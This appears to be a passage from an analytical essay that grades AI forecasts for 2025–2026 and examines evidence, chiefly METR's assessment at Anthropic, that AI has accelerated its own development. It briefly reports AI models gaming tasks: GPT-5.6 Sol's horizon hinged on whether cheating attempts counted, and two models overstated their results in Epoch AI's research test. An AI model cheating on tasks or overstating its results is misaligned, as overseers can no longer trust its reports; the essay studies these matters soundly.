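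The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly because two errors cancelled. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median was about 30% too low among forecasts made before the announcement and about 10% too high among those made afterwards. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a mid-year check, found the same shift towards higher forecasts on RE-Bench.

Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench by 20 points. Some expected companies not to publish high scores, because skill at hacking would invite scrutiny. Others thought the problems were hard and did not look at how fast scores had been rising. Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench, reasoning that a benchmark already past 70% would soon approach its maximum.

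The largest miss was on revenue. The survey supplied an outdated starting value because its figure for OpenAI was from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many people expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the result. This growth is a strong counterexample to Dwarkesh Patel's claim that models were becoming useful only at the rate the pessimists predicted.

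Four further questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own official risk ratings for its models. For three of them, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go up, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. All three went up. Averaging the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) gives a score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anybody's skill, but the results are no evidence that the forecasters predicted OpenAI's ratings as well as they predicted benchmark scores.

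The survey also suggests that a person's general view of AI is a weak reason to trust or distrust their short-term forecasts. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but were about equally accurate. In early 2025, Ege Erdil was publicly arguing that full automation was decades away, yet predicted a higher FrontierMath score than the median AI Digest reader.

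### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra came third out of the 421. In January 2026 she published her errors and new forecasts. Her forecasts for 2025 had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, but her revenue forecast of $17 billion was much too low.

Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, so reaching 24 hours would take 2.3 doublings in a year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours because growth might have sped up recently. Even so, she predicted fewer doublings than there had been in 2025.

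Cotra withdrew the forecast within weeks. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That model was released two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, which held the record when she made the forecast. She did not trust the exact figure because its interval was so wide. She was more impressed by the model solving 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and by agents writing a compiler and a web browser. In her second post on Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

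Besides extrapolating, Cotra considered how projects divide into smaller tasks. An hour-long bug fix is hard to split among several people, but a month-long project usually consists of shorter pieces that a team can divide. If agents can complete 80-hour pieces and manage the division of work, they might handle projects of almost any length, and the time horizon would then rise sharply. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since splitting a large project cleanly can itself take months. A colleague suggested measuring how long a task takes a whole team instead of one person, because the two times diverge as projects grow.

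So far Cotra's first forecast looks better than her second. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original median. Reaching 100 hours by the end of December would take almost two more doublings in about six weeks. But METR had switched to harder tasks by then. Cotra's second forecast was about the kind of task in the old set, which METR could no longer use to measure such long horizons, so nobody can say for certain that the forecast was wrong.

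Cotra also underestimated AI in mathematics. She was about 80% sure that it would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper that a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. By October, OpenAI's models had solved 90 well-known open problems.

### An investor's list

Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, made ten predictions for 2025 and graded five right and five wrong. He did not grade in his own favor. He had predicted that robotaxis would win at least 10% of the ride-hailing market in five large American cities, found that they had done so in three, and marked the prediction wrong.

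Anyone with the same market data would have given that grade. But Toews also predicted "major progress" towards AI that builds better AI, and marked this right because new companies had formed and AI systems had written several accepted research papers, while conceding in the same entry that nobody had got the idea to work. A sceptic could have marked the prediction wrong on the same evidence. Toews also predicted that Donald Trump and Elon Musk would fall out, with meaningful consequences for AI. They did fall out, but Toews acknowledged having to speculate about the consequences.

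The list cannot show whether progress was faster or slower than Toews expected, because none of the ten predictions quantifies AI ability. The score of five out of ten also means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Longer records have the same problem. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half, but a forecaster who made safer predictions could easily score higher.

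### Rules for fair grading

A forecast needs a named source for its result and a rule for what happens if that source changes. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Both of Cotra's forecasts would have been too high under the first rule and too low under the second.

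The survey had similar problems. Its starting score for FrontierMath, about 24% for o3, came from OpenAI, but its final score came from Epoch AI, which had measured o3 at 18.7%. Using Epoch's scores for both, AI gained 22 points rather than 17. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk ratings in April, so the survey's fourth question about those ratings had no answer.

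If a source revises its old figures, it is safer to forecast a gain than a level. Cotra expected the ECI to reach 169 by the end of 2026, about 15 points above the top score she started from. By early December, the top score had risen 16 points since the end of 2025 on the revised figures, almost exactly the gain she expected. The best model's score of 173 was 4 points above her forecast mostly because the revision had also raised older scores.

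The vague parts of a forecast deserve a separate grade, so that a success there does not make up for a missed number. The AI Futures Project does this for its own scenario, comparing the numerical predictions with data and commenting on the narrative separately. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay from 2024, interprets ambiguous wording as a careful reader would have at the time, even if another meaning is easier to defend in hindsight. This rule excludes grading Erdil's forecast by minutes of time horizon, because nobody reading about months of algorithmic progress would have had that measure in mind.

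A grader should record whether each forecast was too high or too low and by how much, rather than only that it was wrong. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, found that most of the predictions it had collected about 2025 overestimated progress, but it warned that people who expect dramatic change are more likely to publish predictions. The AI Digest asked all its forecasters the same questions and found errors in both directions. Its median forecast for AI revenue was too low by almost a factor of two, and its forecast for public concern was too high by a factor of three.

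## Testing whether AI has sped up its own development

Ege Erdil's forecast for 2025 assumed that better algorithms would keep doubling the value of compute every five months. If AI takes over enough of the work of finding those algorithms, the doubling time can shrink. One year can then bring more progress than several earlier years even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth adds the same amount every year. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which AI agents that automate AI research compress many years of progress into months.

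### Feedback and diminishing returns

Each step of progress makes AI a better research assistant, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next step takes more work. Suppose that each 15-point gain on the ECI makes research 1.8 times as productive, and that the next 15 points require 1.5 times as much work. Each step then takes five sixths as long as the one before it: 12 months, then 10, then a little over 8. If each step instead required 1.8 times as much work as the one before, the two effects would cancel and every step would take 12 months. The index would then rise in a straight line even though AI was helping more each year, so a straight line doesn't show that AI contributes nothing to research.

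Acceleration can also continue for years before a claim like Gavin Baker's comes true. If the pace in the example with shrinking steps changes smoothly, the index gains 15 points in the first year, then 18, 24, 33 and 57. The fifth year is the first in which it gains as much as in the previous two years combined. The same formula gives infinite progress by the end of the sixth year, so a limit such as the supply of chips or data, or the time experiments take, would have to slow progress before then.

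### Converting a speed-up into years

If AI progresses at k times its earlier steady pace for a whole year, it makes as much progress in that year as it did in k earlier years. At twice the earlier pace, one year only matches the previous two. Exceeding three earlier years takes more than three times the earlier pace.

These thresholds assume that the speed-up begins on the first day of the test year. If it begins a fraction f of a year earlier, some of the fast progress falls into the reference period. With a reference period of n years, the claim requires

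k > (n − f) + f × k, or k > (n − f) / (1 − f)

If AI development sped up in October 2025, a quarter of a year before 2026 began, the new pace would have to be more than 2.33 times the old one for 2026 to bring more progress than the previous two years combined, and more than 3.67 times for the previous three. The threshold rises again for 2027. At a steady twofold pace from October 2025, 2027 would bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace, compared with 3.25 for 2025 and 2026 combined. The pace would have to rise by more than another 60% for 2027 to exceed that total.

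### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of such a speed-up comes from one company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

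METR measured the pace with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. On this index, a steady trend would have given Anthropic only half as much progress in the past year as in those two years.

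METR's overall judgement was less precise than that interval. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure about broader work. Bot Mutiny adds that other ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which means almost three years' progress at the earlier pace in one year.

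METR's estimate of the speed-up includes models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it added newer, unreleased models.

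The result surprised some experts. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR had doubted that progress would accelerate much because of diminishing returns. If progress also depends on ever more compute, a much faster pace requires a remarkable increase in some other input.

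Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in how fast it appeared to be moving. METR drew its own conclusions and said when they rested on redacted material, but readers have little beyond the benchmark scores to test them against.

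### Separating AI's share from compute

Sam Altman suggested that AI ability rises with the logarithm of compute. If so, compute can steepen the trend in ability only by growing faster than before. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas of work, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

The other inputs must then have sped up by more than the overall factor of 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent slope of METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, compute supplied roughly 7 of those 15 points and better methods supplied 8. If that split is right and compute still supplies 7 points, better methods now supply 22, nearly three times as many as before.

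METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If the share is exactly 80%, AI is responsible for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without its additional help the pace would have been 1.18 times the old one instead of 1.9 times. That help therefore multiplies the pace by about 1.6. METR considered the 80% very uncertain, and thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

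In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). METR instead compares with 2024 and 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. If that help had made them 1.2 times as fast, a further factor of 1.6 would bring the total effect of AI to about 1.9. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its August document than in the public one. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

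Staff reported far larger effects. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May to a survey in an earlier Anthropic report. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

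In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR nevertheless argued that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa is right, progress could rise by less than researchers' output, because they would have twice as many ideas to test on the same chips.

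### Why the public index stayed straight

The public ECI frontier rose at an almost constant rate from the first reasoning models to mid-2026. This seems to conflict with the pace doubling at one of the leading companies from October 2025. Several differences between the two records can explain the apparent conflict, though some matter more than others.

Leaving out the newest unreleased models lowers the estimated acceleration only slightly, from 1.9 to about 1.7, which is still large. Those models matter more for judging whether the acceleration was a single jump or a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz grants that, on public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring and no change of pace otherwise. Anthropic's own scores fit that pattern at the time, with Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the previous trend and Claude Opus 4.7, released later,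 only 1 point above it. A single jump fits much less well once the internal models that followed are included.

A larger part of the explanation is that the frontier tracks only the leader, so it doesn't show when a company behind the leader speeds up. If one company is at 150 points and gains 15 a year, and a rival at 140 speeds up from 15 a year to 29, the slower company still holds the record for almost nine months. The frontier keeps rising at 15 points a year until the rival takes the lead, and only then steepens. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued after METR's report that something like this had happened. OpenAI's models were responsible when the frontier sped up in 2024, and Anthropic's showed no change. Anthropic's slope had a similar doubling in late 2025, which let the company catch up.

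If this is right, the public frontier should have started rising faster once Anthropic took the lead with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The best score in early December was about 4 points above Epoch AI's extended trend, which could be the start of faster growth or normal scatter.

The two indexes also contain different tests. Todd noted that outside estimates put Mythos on the public index's existing trend, but that Anthropic's version, which probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks, made that result less clear. Bot Mutiny reports that the speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR added models from all developers to its analysis. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The difference between the indexes is unlikely to explain everything, however, because nostalgebraist also finds Anthropic's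 break in the ordinary ECI.

The record is also short. dprkay redrew METR's graph with different models and trend lines. One version with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well, and dprkay suspected that the pace had been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old one. Two of the internal versions share dates with public models, which dprkay took to mean that they came from the same base model. If so, they add less information than separate models would. Because the error bars are wide, dprkay did not rule out that the apparent speedup is noise that happens to match what people already expected.

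### Reinforcement learning that arrived late

nostalgebraist doubts the cause as well as the pattern. People attribute OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to reasoning training, since coding agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's speed-up looks much the same, so it may be the same change arriving a year later, with AI assistance contributing little. The overall frontier has not sped up twice, as one might expect if reasoning training and AI assistance had each doubled it.

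METR's finding about compute does not settle this, because a company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning while its total keeps growing at the usual rate. If total training compute grows fivefold a year and the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 50% in one year, compute for reinforcement learning grows fiftyfold that year. The next year it can grow at most tenfold, because the share cannot exceed 100%, and after that it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* gave this kind of low starting point as a reason to expect only a temporary boost. dprkay thinks the share may already be too high to double again.

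METR conceded part of the argument when it listed an unusually slow period between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high. But it also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it thought AI's share of the speed-up had grown over time. A delayed switch to reasoning training would explain a single change of pace in late 2025, but not a pace that keeps rising through 2026. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that could show which of these happened.

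The comparison with OpenAI weakens the case that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, yet the company's internal version of the ECI has risen only slightly faster than the public trend. Either Anthropic uses AI far better, or agents had not yet had time to affect OpenAI's finished models, or something other than AI assistance caused Anthropic's faster progress.

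### Staff and spending

Anthropic also has more people and more money than it had in 2024. Two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, described only as a factor other than AI. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, though new staff take time to become experts.

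Spending on agents makes it harder to separate AI's contribution from that of other inputs. If a company doubles its researchers' budgets for running agents and they get more done, one can credit either the AI or the extra money. At OpenAI, the researcher at the 90th percentile used about $7,500 of computing a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. At list prices, that is almost $1.9 million over 250 working days. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay sees room for only a few more doublings before the spending becomes unaffordable. More efficient agents would postpone that limit.

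The distinction affects how long the speed-up can last. Better models can keep raising the pace as long as they keep improving, but a company cannot double its agent budget every few weeks for a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information.

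### Can AI do the research alone?

AI would have to do more than assist researchers for feedback to become very strong. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not been exposed to. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of the ability to invent one.

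These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. A researcher who can test an idea in a day instead of a week gets more done, even if AI contributes none of the ideas. Epoch AI's test therefore counts against the view that AI already carries out AI development without people, but it is much weaker evidence against the view that AI assistance has doubled the pace. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" in autonomous work, and the test did not include their newest internal models.

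Naam's data on real work suggest another limit on the feedback, which depends on how well AI does research. Research is messier than the well-specified tasks in AECI. If performance on messy work falls further and further behind benchmark scores, each additional point on the index speeds up research less than the one before. Naam could hardly test this at Anthropic because it had not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

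Whether AI has sped up its own development matters for assessing risk as well as for forecasting. In its other review of the same date, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

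### What 2027 would have to show

The explanations predict different results for the coming year, though several could be partly true at once.

| Explanation | Anthropic on its own index | Other leading companies | Public frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research assistance feeds on itself | Rises well above twice the old pace | Speed up as their agents improve | Steepens repeatedly |
| Reasoning training arrived late and had a lasting effect | Stays near twice the old pace | No new speed-up | Steepens once, if Anthropic stays ahead |
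| Reasoning training gave a temporary boost | Falls back towards the old pace | Slow down too, if they have reached the same limit | Flattens |
| More staff and larger agent budgets | Slows when budgets and hiring do | Speed up if they spend more | Follows spending |
| Noise or a change in what the index measures | The estimated speed-up shrinks as new models arrive | No new speed-up | Stays straight even with Anthropic in the lead |

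OpenAI's and Google's results would be especially informative. Both companies switched to reasoning training earlier, so a late switch cannot explain a new speed-up. If their progress sped up without faster growth in compute, staff or spending, AI assistance would be the most likely cause.

A doubling should be easy to see in a full year of public data. If Anthropic stays in the lead and a point on its index is about equal to a point on the public one, the frontier would rise by about 29 points in 2027, from 173 to about 202, compared with 16 in each of the two previous years. That rise would still be 3 points short of matching 2025 and 2026 combined, and 11 short of the margin in the sample claim.
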